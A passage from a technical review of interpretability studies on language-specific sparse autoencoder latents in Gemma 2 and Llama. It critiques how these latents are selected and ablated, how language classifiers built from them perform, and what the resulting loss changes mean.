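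They did not test Gemma 2. Nothing in the procedure is specific to Llama or Gemma 3, so it should run unchanged on Gemma Scope dictionaries, but the number of latents it would leave is unknown.

| Score | Comparison | Measure | Likely false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | nine other languages | mean activation | latents shared by a few related languages |
| Chou and colleagues | English | mean or last-token activation | latents shared by several languages other than English |
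| Andrylie and colleagues | 14 other languages | share of tokens on which the latent is active | latents moderately active in many languages |
| Wong and colleagues | random tokens | share of sentences in which the latent is active | latents shared with related languages |

All of these errors are easy to guard against by listing the mean activation and activation probability of the few candidates a search produces in every available language, including the target's closest relatives. Such a list makes it obvious when a latent responds to both Spanish and Portuguese, whichever score was used to find it.

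### What the searches found in Gemma 2

In Gemma 2, one latent per layer usually stands out for each language. Deng and colleagues found that at layer 20 of the 2B model, scores fall steeply after the top-ranked latent for most languages, although for some the second-ranked latent also has a large score. They saw similar patterns at other layers and in the 9B model. For example, latent 13788 at layer 10 of the 2B model has a high mean activation on Chinese and a very low one on the other nine languages.

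They also compare the top four latents with one arbitrary latent, number 2000, whose score is close to zero. This comparison is weak evidence, because the highest of thousands of scores will beat an arbitrary one even if no latent is tied to any language. The steep drop after the top-ranked latent is better evidence, since chance differences among thousands of latents would more likely produce several top scores of similar size. Scoring the chosen latents on sentences not used to choose them would strengthen the case further.

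Andrylie and colleagues found dozens of specific latents for some languages, but those counts combine all layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found 540 out of about two million latents. That is an average of 36 per language, or about two per language at each of the model's 16 layers. The counts vary a lot, with 5 for Spanish, 13 for German and 26 for Russian. These figures don't carry over to Gemma 2, which has more layers and dictionaries of a different design. In both sizes of Gemma 2, English has the fewest specific latents of the 15 languages.

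Andrylie and colleagues found that language-specific latents are most common in the middle to final layers. This fits their view that the late layers turn a largely language-independent representation back into a particular language. The pattern may depend on the search method, though. Wong and colleagues used random-token filtering on Llama 3.1 8B and found that these latents were most common in the earliest and latest layers. The late ones were much more active, so a score based on activation strength would favour late layers even where the number of latents is similar.

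Residual-stream counts can also include the same signal more than once, at successive layers. Chou and colleagues found a likely case when they traced the language latents of the 9B model back to their sources. They split the residual stream into the contributions of each layer's attention and MLP parts, and took the dot product of each contribution with the latent's direction. For the Chinese latents at layers 23 and 29, the largest contribution came from the same layer's attention. At layers 30 to 33, it came from the output of layer 29. The Chinese latents at those four layers therefore seem to pick up much the same signal as the one at layer 29, through different dictionaries. The other three languages gave similar results.

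### Identifying a text's language from its latents

If the selected latents follow language, they should be enough to identify the language of a text. Andrylie and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that counts how many times each language's specific latents are active, over all tokens and layers, and picks the language with the highest count. They compared it with fastText and with a similar classifier based on language-specific neurons, using texts in 15 languages from WiLI-2018, a standard test set. The last row of the table averages the results they report for each language.

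| Texts identified correctly | 2B latents | 2B neurons | 9B latents | 9B neurons | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 languages | 92.4% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| English | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Average of the other 14 | 98.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

The latents recognise texts in languages other than English as reliably as fastText does. Their lower overall accuracy comes entirely from English, which the 9B model's latents never identified correctly. Latents did better than neurons in the 2B model but only about as well in the 9B, so the table provides little evidence that latents are much better for this purpose.

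The classifier assigned most of the English texts to one or two other languages. In the 9B model, it labelled more than twice as many texts Turkish as there were Turkish texts. The other 13 languages together had too few errors to account for this excess, so it must have labelled at least 85% of the English texts Turkish. In the 2B model, it labelled at least 70% of them Italian or Turkish.

Turkish and Italian scored badly because the classifier mislabelled English texts as Turkish or Italian. In Andrylie and colleagues' own results, it recognised 99.6% of the Turkish texts with the 2B model and 100% with the 9B, and 96.2% of the Italian texts with both. They suggest that the poor Turkish scores reflect limited ability in Turkish, in both the models and the dictionaries, and that the 9B model may be better at Italian than the 2B. But the mislabelled English texts don't measure how well Gemma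 2 handles either language.

Their other explanation is more convincing. The classifier adds up activations, so a language with many latents can get the highest count even on text in another language. Suppose English has one latent, active on half of all English tokens, while Turkish has 40, each active on 3% of English tokens. On an English text of 100 tokens, the English count is 50 and the Turkish count is 120. JumpReLU dictionaries may make this worse, because they don't limit how many latents are active on a token. Dividing each count by the number of latents for that language would give 50 for English and 3 for Turkish, which correctly identifies the text as English. This correction requires the text's language to have at least one latent.

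The same bias appears in mixed text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the classifier labelled a German sentence about a Russian chess player as Russian. The sentence contains her name in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and Russian has twice as many language-specific latents as German in that model.

### Why English has so few specific latents

English is an exception in every study that looks for English latents. Besides the low counts in Gemma 2, Wong and colleagues found fewer specific latents for English than for other languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Even the most active of these was barely active, and removing them hardly changed the loss at most layers. Deng and colleagues report only non-English results after their initial search, because English is the main language of most models and often behaves differently. Chou and colleagues use English as the baseline, so they don't look for latents specific to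 it.

One explanation is that the dictionaries divide English too finely. Andrylie and colleagues attribute this to the mostly English training text, which favours latents for English patterns. English may then have many latents that are each active on only some English text and so fail the 10% and 98% filters. Even among the English latents that passed in Llama 3.2 1B, one responds mainly to conversation and narrative and another to formal writing. Counts for the other languages give some support to this explanation. The training text for the Llama dictionaries was 74% English, with German, Spanish, French and Italian making up the rest, and all five have fewer specific latents than the remaining ten.

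Languages almost absent from the training text have more latents specific to them, even though training tends to neglect rare patterns. This is possible because the filters count only broad latents. A dictionary may describe Korean with a few latents that are active on most Korean text and miss its finer details entirely. A high count of specific latents therefore doesn't show that a dictionary covers a language well.

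Wong and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on the language model itself. If the model represents general concepts in a partly English form, latents active on English text will also be active on its translations, so no score will class them as specific to English. On this view, better dictionaries would not help much, because the model mixes English with everything else it represents.

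The dictionaries may not fully explain why English is hard to identify. The neuron classifier, which uses no dictionary, recognised fewer than 10% of English texts in either size of Gemma 2. This is consistent with English being hard to isolate in the model itself, although the classifier's bias towards languages with many units could also contribute.

Random-token filtering may have an extra problem with English. Vocabularies usually contain many English words and word fragments, so most random sequences will include some. A latent that responds to individual English words could then be active in nearly every random sequence, and the filter would discard it as common to all languages.

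Dictionaries trained on equal amounts of text in many languages, like those the Saarland group made for Gemma 2 9B, could help distinguish between these explanations. If English had more broad, specific latents in such a dictionary, the English-heavy training text would be the likely cause. If English still had very few, the cause would more likely lie in Gemma 2.

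## Testing whether a latent tracks words, script or context

The scores used to select a "Spanish latent" show that it is more active on Spanish text than on other text, but they don't show what in the text activates it. It might respond to Spanish words in general, to a few very common ones such as "de" and "que", or to any word in a Spanish passage, even a non-Spanish one. A latent for a language like Thai or Korean might also respond to the script alone, because most samples include no other language that uses the same script.

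Sentences that mix languages can separate these possibilities. The table shows what each one predicts for a supposed Spanish latent.

| What the latent detects | Spanish noun in a French sentence | French noun in a Spanish sentence | French noun alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish words in general | active | quiet | quiet |
| a few common Spanish words | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| the Latin alphabet | active | active | active |
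| a Spanish passage | quiet | active | quiet |

A latent for a few common words can pass even strict filters, because articles and prepositions occur in almost every sentence. Andrylie and colleagues listed the tokens that each language-specific latent in Llama 3.2 1B most promotes. These include "le", "les" and "la" for one French latent at layer 13, and "di", "del" and "della" for an Italian one at layer 14. The lists only suggest that these latents respond to function words, since the tokens a latent promotes can differ from those that activate it. Comparing each latent's activation on function words and on other words would test this more directly.

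### Nouns in another language's sentence

Deng and colleagues tested language-specific latents on sentences that mix languages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, and made eight variants of each by replacing the noun with its equivalent in other languages. For example, one English sentence about a museum visitor ends in "gallery", and a variant ends in "galería". They measured the latents' mean activation on the noun, both after the rest of the sentence and on its own.

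In Gemma 2 2B, French and Korean nouns on their own barely activated the Spanish latent at any layer. After a Spanish lead-in, the same nouns activated it more, though still less than Spanish nouns did. The lead-in also reduced the French latent's activation on French nouns and the Korean latent's activation on Korean nouns. Both effects were larger for French than for Korean, and larger in deeper layers. Deng and colleagues found similar patterns with Japanese and Thai lead-ins, and in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

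The Spanish latent seems to respond to both the word and the surrounding passage. French nouns don't activate it on their own, so it can't simply be detecting the Latin alphabet. It also can't be responding only to Spanish words, because a Korean noun activates it in a Spanish sentence.

At least two things could explain why the passage matters more in deeper layers. Attention adds information from earlier tokens at every layer, so the noun's vector accumulates information about the sentence. Later layers also have to predict the next token, which in a Spanish sentence will probably be Spanish, so a late "Spanish latent" may partly represent the language of the predicted token. A Spanish sentence that introduces a French quotation could distinguish these explanations, since the passage so far would be Spanish but the next word would be French.

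Deng and colleagues give their results only as plots, and with just five sentences per language, one unusual noun could noticeably change an average. The small sample matters most for the difference between French and Korean, which they tentatively attribute to the similarity of French and Spanish. French nouns are often spelled much like Spanish ones ("galerie" and "galería"), while Korean nouns never are, so the difference may come from the spelling of a handful of words. Testing more models on the same sentences doesn't solve this problem.

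The baseline is also a problem because a noun on its own has no context and stands at the start of the text, where activations are often unusual. Some of the fall in the French latent's activation might therefore occur after a lead-in in any language. A better baseline would be the same French noun at the end of a French sentence.

### The same language in another script

The noun test can't distinguish a Korean latent from a latent for Hangul, the Korean alphabet, because all the Korean nouns are in Hangul. Separating language from script requires text in the same language but a different script.

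Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B. They took FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages and used a standard transliteration program to write the non-Latin ones in Latin letters, with and without diacritics. For Gemma 2, they used Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries and counted only the 200 most active latents on each token. They selected latents by Andrylie and colleagues' entropy method, separately for the original and romanised text, and compared the two selections. They did the same for individual neurons.

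They measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between original and romanised text was typically below 0.3 for both latents and neurons, except in Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. Overlap between romanised text and English was near zero. Results were similar for both sizes of Gemma 2, although overlap rose somewhat in the middle layers of the 2B model, whereas for latents in Llama 3.2 1B it stayed low in all layers.

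Verma and colleagues call the sets of latents selected for Hindi and romanised Hindi "near-disjoint", but this is too strong for a Jaccard similarity close to 0.3. Two sets of 100 latents that share 46 have a similarity of 46/154, or about 0.3, so nearly half of the latents selected for Hindi could also be selected for romanised Hindi.

Comparing the sets of latents selected for each script also exaggerates small changes. Because of the method's 10% cutoff, a latent active on 12% of tokens in ordinary Hindi and 9% in romanised Hindi would be missing from the second set, although its activity has hardly changed. A more informative test would be to choose the latents once, on ordinary Hindi, and measure how active they are on the romanised sentences.

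The overlap may also be low because the models don't understand romanised text well. Verma and colleagues tested this by having the models translate romanised text into English. The table gives BERTScores for six of the languages, measuring how close the translations are in meaning to reference translations.

| Source language | 2B, original script | 2B, romanised | 9B, original script | 9B, romanised |
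|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They conclude that poor understanding doesn't explain the low overlap. This is convincing for Russian in the 9B model, but much less so for Korean and Japanese, which even that model translates badly from Latin letters. The Llama results also suggest that understanding plays some part, since the overlap rose from about 0.11 in the 1B model to about 0.25 in the 8B, which translates romanised text better. If the sets being compared are equal in size, the shared portion of each rose from about 20% to about 40%.

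The near-zero overlap with English is weak evidence that romanised text gets a separate representation. Gemma 2 has very few latents specific to English, and a small set can't have a high Jaccard similarity with a much larger one. Spanish or Vietnamese would be a better comparison.

Some latents respond to a language's words in more than one script. One example is from the German sentence about a Russian chess player that Andrylie and colleagues' classifier labelled as Russian. One Russian latent, at layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B, was active on the Cyrillic spelling of her name, while another, at layer 10, was active on both the Cyrillic spelling and the German one, "Olga Alexandrowna Girja". The German spelling comes first and the model reads from left to right, so the Cyrillic letters can't have caused the activation on the German spelling. The layer 10 latent may respond to Russian names rather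 than to Russian as a language, but it isn't limited to one script.

### Word order and linguistic structure

Verma and colleagues also argue that these latents and neurons depend little on linguistic structure. They shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the selection. In Llama 3.2 1B, overlap with the original selection often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, and was lower for several languages in Latin script. In Gemma 2 2B, overlap was high for both latents and neurons, though some languages had so few latents that they had to pool those shared by up to five languages.

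This shows that most of the selected latents don't need normal word order. It provides little evidence about whether they respond to single words or to the passage, because a shuffled Spanish sentence still contains the same Spanish words. For Thai, Chinese and Japanese, the result also depends on how the words were separated, since splitting the text at spaces before shuffling would leave many sentences almost unchanged.

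Verma and colleagues also found some sensitivity to structure. They tested how well each latent's or neuron's average activation in a language predicts that language's family, syntax and sound system. The latents and neurons selected for both the original and the romanised text predicted these properties best. However, the researchers report the best-predicted property in each category, and with few languages to compare, some good predictions will arise by chance.

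Finally, they changed the activations of neurons, though not latents, to see which neurons the model relies on. In Gemma 2 2B, they replaced each neuron's activation on English text with its average on Hindi text, and vice versa. Replacing the neurons selected only for ordinary English multiplied perplexity on English by 5.2. On Hindi, replacing the neurons selected for both scripts multiplied perplexity by 2.2, compared with 1.04 for random neurons, a larger effect than this account would suggest. Gemma 2 therefore seems to rely on some neurons that are not tied to one script.

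These findings don't conflict with the noun test. Deng and colleagues kept the noun's script and changed the text before it, while Verma and colleagues changed the script of the whole text. A latent could respond to the surrounding passage but not activate when that passage is written in an unfamiliar script. The two groups also studied different sites, the residual stream and the MLP output, though context from earlier words can affect latents at both. Romanising the text before the noun in Deng and colleagues' sentences, and recording latents at both sites, would test the two effects together.

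### Latents shared by related languages

French and Spanish pose a different problem because they share an alphabet, many word roots and much of their grammar. Their top latents overlap at six layers of Gemma 2 2B, but these may not be six separate cases of sharing, since dictionaries at different layers can pick up the same signal. Comparing the decoder directions of latents from different layers, and checking whether they are active on the same tokens, would show whether they match.

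A latent active on both French and Spanish might respond to Romance languages, to word endings common in the two languages, or to accented Latin letters. Testing it on Portuguese and Vietnamese, both in Deng and colleagues' ten-language sample, could help distinguish these possibilities. A latent for Romance languages should be active on Portuguese but inactive on Vietnamese, while one for accented letters should be active on both. The selection score would hardly help, because it drops only slightly when a latent is shared with one or two related languages. Shared latents also help explain why removing French latents sometimes harms Spanish.

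In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found 503 latents shared by two or more languages. The Romance languages shared especially many, as did Russian and Bulgarian. Script could account for some of this, since Russian and Bulgarian both use Cyrillic. Script less obviously explains the moderate overlap of Korean with Chinese and Japanese, which they suggest may reflect borrowed vocabulary. Llama's tokenizer may also lack whole tokens for many characters in all three languages, in which case some shared latents may respond to fragments of characters.

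### Automated descriptions

Reading examples for hundreds of latents takes a long time, so researchers often have language models describe them. Andrylie and colleagues did this for the 540 language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B, at a cost of about $50. For each latent, GPT-4.1 read the 40 examples with the strongest activations and wrote a description. A language model then received the description and 100 examples, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. It judged whole sentences in one version of the test, called detection, and highlighted words in the other, called fuzzing.

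Median accuracy was 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, against 50% for guessing. Average detection accuracy ranged from 86% for German latents to 59% for English ones. Across both tests, precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64. The model's predictions that an example would activate the latent were usually right, but it missed about a third of the examples that did. Andrylie and colleagues did not report such scores for Gemma 2.

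They attribute the low recall to the choice of examples. The strongest activations may have something in common that the weaker ones lack, and the description then covers only the strongest. For example, GPT-4.1 described a latent at layer 10 as marking names, numbers and terms related to King Sejong, the Joseon dynasty and the invention of Hangul, and Andrylie and colleagues cite it as a latent for Korean history and culture. But it was active on 27% of all Korean tokens and in every Korean FLORES+ sentence, so "Korean text" would have been a much better description. In the detection test, GPT-4.1's description identified only 2 of the 50 examples that activated the latent.

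Parallel text can make this bias worse. The eight texts that most strongly activated a similar Korean latent at layer 12 were all versions, in several languages, of two FLORES+ sentences about King Sejong and his alphabet. The examples given to GPT-4.1 therefore repeated the same content, which it could easily mistake for the latent's meaning. The description of the English latent as responding to conversation and narrative has a similar problem, because the latent was also active in 990 of the 997 English FLORES+ sentences, which are mostly formal prose.

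Showing the describing model both weak and strong activations, and only one translation of each sentence, would help. Even then, a high score might not distinguish a latent that tracks language from one that tracks script. Nearly all the examples that fail to activate a Korean latent will be in other languages, so the descriptions "Korean text" and "text in Hangul" would score about equally well. Telling them apart would require a test set that includes romanised Korean and Korean words inside foreign sentences.

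## Measuring what a language loses when its latents are removed

To test whether Gemma 2 uses its language latents, two groups have removed them and measured how much worse the model predicts text in each language. They removed the latents in different ways, which affects what their results mean.

### Three ways to remove a latent

The mildest method is to set the latent's activation to zero and leave the rest of the vector alone, including the dictionary's reconstruction error. This subtracts exactly what the latent contributed on that token. For a latent $s$ with activation $f_s(x)$ and decoder direction $d_s$, the new vector is

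$$x' = x - f_s(x)\,d_s$$

Andrylie and colleagues instead subtract the same amount of the direction from every token, whether or not the latent is active there. They set the amount as a fraction of $z_s^{\max}$, the latent's highest activation in their multilingual sample:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, z_s^{\max} d_s$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the latent and a positive one amplifies it.

Deng and colleagues use directional ablation, which removes everything in the vector that lies along the latent's direction. With $\hat{d}_s$ as the direction scaled to length one, the formula is

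$$x' = x - \hat{d}_s\,(\hat{d}_s^{\top} x)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, the extent of $x$ along the direction.

Suppose the model's activation vector is (3, 4), and the latent has direction (1, 0) and activation 2. Setting the latent to zero leaves (1, 4), while directional ablation leaves (0, 4). The table also includes a token on which the latent is inactive, and a fixed subtraction with a maximum activation of 40 and an $\alpha$ of −0.1.

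| Intervention | Latent active, vector (3, 4) | Latent silent, vector (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the activation to zero | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Subtracting a fixed amount | (−1, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Directional ablation removes 3 units from the active token, although the latent contributed only 2. The extra unit could come from other latents with overlapping directions, the decoder's constant term, or the reconstruction error. Directional ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on the direction, which is broader than testing whether it depends on the latent. The fixed subtraction can remove more of the direction than the token contains, leaving a negative component that may never have occurred in training.

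If two latents have overlapping directions, removing one and then the other can restore part of the first. For example, removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and then removing (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.92, 1.44), which again has a component along (1, 0). Replacing the two directions with a perpendicular pair that spans the same plane avoids this.

### Removing two latents at one layer

For each target language, Deng and colleagues took the two latents with the highest scores at a layer and removed both directions at that layer only. They repeated this layer by layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss on text in the target language and in other languages. They appear to have used 500 FLORES sentences per language, separate from the 100 they had used to choose the latents.

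In all three models, the loss rose much more on the target language than on the others, though by how much varied greatly across layers. Wong and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with latents chosen by random-token filtering.

Deng and colleagues published these results only as plots, and their released code also produces plots, so getting exact values for each layer would require rerunning it. The plots' scales roughly indicate the largest rises, which presumably occur on the target language's own text when both latents are removed.

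| Latents removed | Largest rise in loss, 2B | Largest rise in loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| French | about 8 nats | about 6 nats |
| Spanish | about 12 nats | about 12 nats |
| Thai | about 12 nats | about 12 nats |

A rise of 8 nats in loss divides the probability of the correct token by about 3,000. Assigning equal probability to all of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5 nats. The loss on Spanish must have been a few nats before the intervention, so a rise of 12 would make the model worse than uniform guessing. Removing the model's knowledge of Spanish could not by itself explain this, because a model with no Spanish could still spread probability over many tokens. At the worst layers, the model must be assigning high probability to the wrong tokens. These might be words in another language, or nonsense produced because the later layers can no longer use their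 input.

The size of the intervention changes with depth, so differences between layers may not show where Gemma 2 handles each language. In the 2B model, the scale for the top latents' selection scores runs to about 8 at layer 0, 30 at layer 16 and 400 at layer 25. The residual stream vector usually grows with depth as well, so the share removed may grow less than these figures do. Later layers can also repair early damage by inferring the language again from the words, but few layers remain to repair damage near the end.

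Averaging the rise in loss across the other languages can hide a large rise in one of them. If removing a Chinese latent raised the loss on Japanese by 1.8 nats and left eight other languages unchanged, the average rise would be only 0.2. This could happen with latent 13788, the Chinese latent at layer 10 of the 2B model, because it also activates on Japanese and Korean. Its mean activation is 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean, and zero on English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

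For the French, Spanish and Thai latents, Deng and colleagues also plot each test language separately. Removing the French latents from the 2B model barely changed the loss on Japanese at any layer, but substantially raised the loss on Spanish at some layers. They attribute this rise to the latents that French and Spanish share.

### Whether two French latents work together

Deng and colleagues also removed the top two French latents, first separately and then together. At some layers, removing both raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate rises. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect roughly equaled the sum at every layer. They conclude that a language's latents have a "synergistic relationship".

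The measurements don't establish this, because cross-entropy loss is not linear in the logits. Suppose a model is choosing between the correct French word and one rival, and the correct word's logit is 4 points higher. Each of two French latents adds 3 points to that lead, independently of the other. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct word's lead.

| Latents removed | Lead of the correct word | Loss | Rise in loss |
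|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.02 | – |
| either one | 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| both | −2 | 2.13 | 2.11 |

Removing both latents raises the loss by about 3.6 times the sum of the increases from removing each alone, even though the latents' contributions add. Removing one latent eliminates most of the correct word's lead, and removing the other as well makes the wrong word more likely than the correct one. By the same measure, a latent would be in synergy with itself, since removing half of one latent's contribution raises the loss by 0.06 and removing all of it raises the loss by 0.30, about five times as much.

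The comparison with Spanish and Japanese doesn't rule this out. If each latent contributed only 0.1 points to the lead in Japanese, the separate rises would be about 0.002 each and the joint rise about 0.004. Small effects look additive on almost any smooth curve. Spanish is a better comparison because its loss rises noticeably at some layers. But at the six layers where the French and Spanish lists overlap, the shared latent is the second-ranked French one. If the top-ranked French latent has little effect on Spanish loss, removing both has about the same effect as removing the shared one alone, and the effects are additive whatever the shape of the curve.

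The two latents may also be redundant. If both carry the same signal and the model needs only one, removing either would have little effect, but removing both would have a large one. That would be a real relation between the latents, but they would be substituting for each other rather than working together.

Measuring the correct token's lead in logits would remove the distortion from the loss. The layers after the intervention are also nonlinear, so it would help to compare the French latents with two unrelated directions, each chosen so that removing it alone raises the French loss as much as removing one of the latents. If removing both directions also did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, there would be no reason to think that the French latents have a special relationship.

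### Suppressing all of a language's latents at once

Andrylie and colleagues suppressed every latent specific to a language in the MLP outputs of all layers at once and measured perplexity on the FLORES+ test set. They did the same with language-specific neurons. Most of their discussion concerns Llama 3.2 1B, but their appendix gives full results for Gemma 2 2B with $\alpha$ at −0.1. The table shows the change in perplexity for nine of the 15 languages, with the worst-affected other language in brackets.

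| Language suppressed | Latents: same language | Latents: worst other | Neurons: same language | Neurons: worst other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | about 10,000 | 14.1 (Chinese) | 3.2 | 4.2 (Chinese) |
| Turkish | about 1,000 | 27.6 (Chinese) | 27.5 | 4.0 (Spanish) |
| Bulgarian | 601.4 | 28.4 (Chinese) | 15.5 | 6.9 (Chinese) |
| German | 57.2 | 21.8 (Chinese) | 5.4 | 3.6 (Chinese) |
| Korean | 13.9 | 6.5 (Turkish) | 3.6 | 21.8 (Bulgarian) |
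| Spanish | 11.3 | 5.1 (Chinese) | 5.8 | 5.1 (Chinese) |
| Hindi | 5.9 | 6.8 (Chinese) | 1.5 | 6.4 (Turkish) |
| Russian | 3.2 | 10.4 (Bulgarian) | 2.9 | 5.6 (Vietnamese) |
| English | 1.3 | 0.3 (German) | 1.3 | 2.6 (Bulgarian, Chinese) |

With latents, the suppressed language suffered the largest rise in 13 of the 15 cases. With neurons it did so in only nine.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence of selectivity than directional ablation provides. Directional ablation removes more from French tokens than from Thai ones, because French tokens have more of the French direction, and the larger change might do more damage whatever its direction. Here, the intervention subtracts the same vector from every token. Performance on French still collapses while perplexity on Thai rises by only 4.3, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference.

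These are differences in perplexity, so they depend heavily on the starting perplexity. Suppressing the Hindi latents raises perplexity more on Chinese than on Hindi, but it may still harm Hindi more. Andrylie and colleagues don't give starting perplexities for Gemma 2, but in Llama 3.2 1B they were 9.9 for Hindi and 49.4 for Chinese. If Gemma 2's were similar, the loss would have risen by about 0.47 nats on Hindi and 0.13 on Chinese. A high starting perplexity probably also explains why Chinese is so often the worst-affected other language.

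The Russian result is harder to explain away because Llama's perplexities on Russian and Bulgarian are almost the same. The filters that selected the Russian latents let each one activate up to half as often on Bulgarian text as on Russian, and latents' directions can overlap even when their activations don't. Whatever the reason, these latents are specific to Russian in their activations but not in their effects. By contrast, suppressing the Bulgarian latents raised perplexity by 601.4 on Bulgarian and 14.6 on Russian.

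The figures also do not rank languages by how much Gemma 2 depends on their latents. Each language has a different number of latents, and each latent has its own maximum activation, so the total subtraction differs between languages. English has the fewest latents and also shows the smallest change.

Andrylie and colleagues attribute the more isolated effects of latents to latents being less polysemantic than neurons. Latents also had more isolated effects in Llama. Suppressing its Portuguese latents raised perplexity by 484 on Portuguese and by no more than 11 on any other language. Suppressing its Portuguese neurons at the same strength raised perplexity by 4.0 on Portuguese and by up to 2.3 on other languages. But a latent had to pass the half-maximum filter to be selected, while a neuron could count as specific to several languages at once. Some of the latents' advantage may therefore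 come from the stricter filter.

The two interventions also differed in strength. Suppressing French latents in Gemma 2 raised perplexity on the other 14 languages by an average of 7.1, while suppressing French neurons raised it by 1.6, so suppressing the latents did more harm everywhere. A fairer test would apply the same filters to latents and neurons, adjust the intervention strengths until both raised the French loss equally, and then compare the harm to other languages.

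### What the model has lost

A selective rise in loss shows that the model relies on a direction much more to predict text in one language than in others, but not what the direction does. Suppose the next word in a French sentence is "tapis", and the model gives it a probability of 0.4. After the intervention, the model gives "tapis" only 0.004 and most of the probability to the English word "mat". The loss on that word rises by 4.6 nats, even though the model still predicts a word with the right meaning. The loss could rise by the same amount if the model could no longer recall the word or follow French grammar.

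Experiments on other models suggest that the choice of output language can fail separately. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports the effects of removing a single language direction from Qwen 3.5 2B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without the intervention, 89% of the characters in the model's output were Chinese. Removing the direction in early and middle layers changed little, but removing it at layer 24 cut the share to 17.6%, apparently because the model fell back on English. Loss on Chinese text would presumably rise sharply in such a model, even if it still understood Chinese.

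Language and content also seem to become available at different depths. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using sentences that the model translated well in one language pair and badly in another. They copied the residual stream vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. When the successful translation was into English, copying at layers 15 and 16 switched most outputs to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the vector supplied the language rather than the content.

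Content followed one layer later, at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, copying the vector from the correct run into the wrong one gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a vector from a different question never gave accuracy much above chance. The choice among languages other than English was settled only around layer 24. If Gemma 2 is organised similarly, removing a direction could disturb mainly the output language at one layer and the content at another.

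Qian and Scherrer also found that adding a single direction reproduced the switch to English, but no set of latents did. Later in the model, latents clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing the vector at the end of the prompt did not change the output language. Removing latents can therefore miss part of a language signal, and a latent that encodes the language may have no effect at the position where researchers intervene.

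Low loss on other languages also doesn't prove that they are unharmed. Andrylie and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on XWinograd, in which the model decides which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so guessing gives 50%. When they suppressed Japanese latents in all layers at an $\alpha$ of −0.2, accuracy in English fell from 81.3% to 51.7%. At half that strength, the same suppression had raised English perplexity by only 1.0, from about 40. The harm may begin only above a certain strength, but the result shows why loss alone is a weak check for side effects. Suppressing French latents changed accuracy by less than two points in every language, including French. When they limited the suppression to layers 3 to 13, no result changed by more than six points.

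Another Gemma 2 result suggests that output language is at least part of the explanation. When Andrylie and colleagues amplified the French latents ($\alpha$ of 0.1), perplexity on French barely changed, while perplexity on Italian, Spanish and Portuguese rose by about 10,000. A model pushed towards predicting French words would fail on Italian text like this. But perplexity rose about as much on Bulgarian and Vietnamese, and by only 5.2 on English, so a general preference for French words can't be the whole explanation.

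### Controls that would separate the explanations

Different kinds of damage should leave different traces on other tests. The table gives the results to expect after removing French latents.

| What the model lost | Reading questions in French, answered in English | Choosing the correct French verb form | Equal-sized change in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| choice of output language | little change | little change | much less harm to French |
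| French grammar | some fall | large fall | much less harm to French |
| knowledge of French words | large fall | some fall | much less harm to French |
| nothing specific, only general disruption | large fall | large fall | similar harm to French |

A random-direction control should remove as much from each token's vector as ablating the French latent's direction does. Directional ablation along a random direction would remove far too little, because in the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions a vector typically extends only 1/48 of its length, or about 2%, along a random direction. A fair control would instead subtract a random vector of the same length as the component the French ablation removes from that token.

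In *Steering the Language Axis*, adding the language direction at layer 18 turned English output into text with 99.4% Chinese characters, while adding a random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Andrylie and colleagues report an equal-sized random control for removing latents.

Even this control may be too easy to pass, because random noise often has little effect on a model when it lies along directions the model doesn't use. A harder test would be to remove latents that are as active on French as the French latents but are also active in other languages. Andrylie and colleagues ran a similar test in Llama 3.2 1B by suppressing the latents shared by all 15 languages. At an $\alpha$ of −0.2, perplexity rose only from 18.4 to 18.7 on French and from 61.5 to 65.4 on Turkish. But they did not match the size of this intervention to that of the language-specific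 one.

The effect on each related language should be reported separately, in nats, and the closest relatives should be included. French latents should be tested on Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and Russian latents on Bulgarian and preferably Ukrainian. Thai and Japanese are useful for detecting general disruption, but not for distinguishing a French latent from one for all Romance languages, since removing either would not harm performance in Thai or Japanese.

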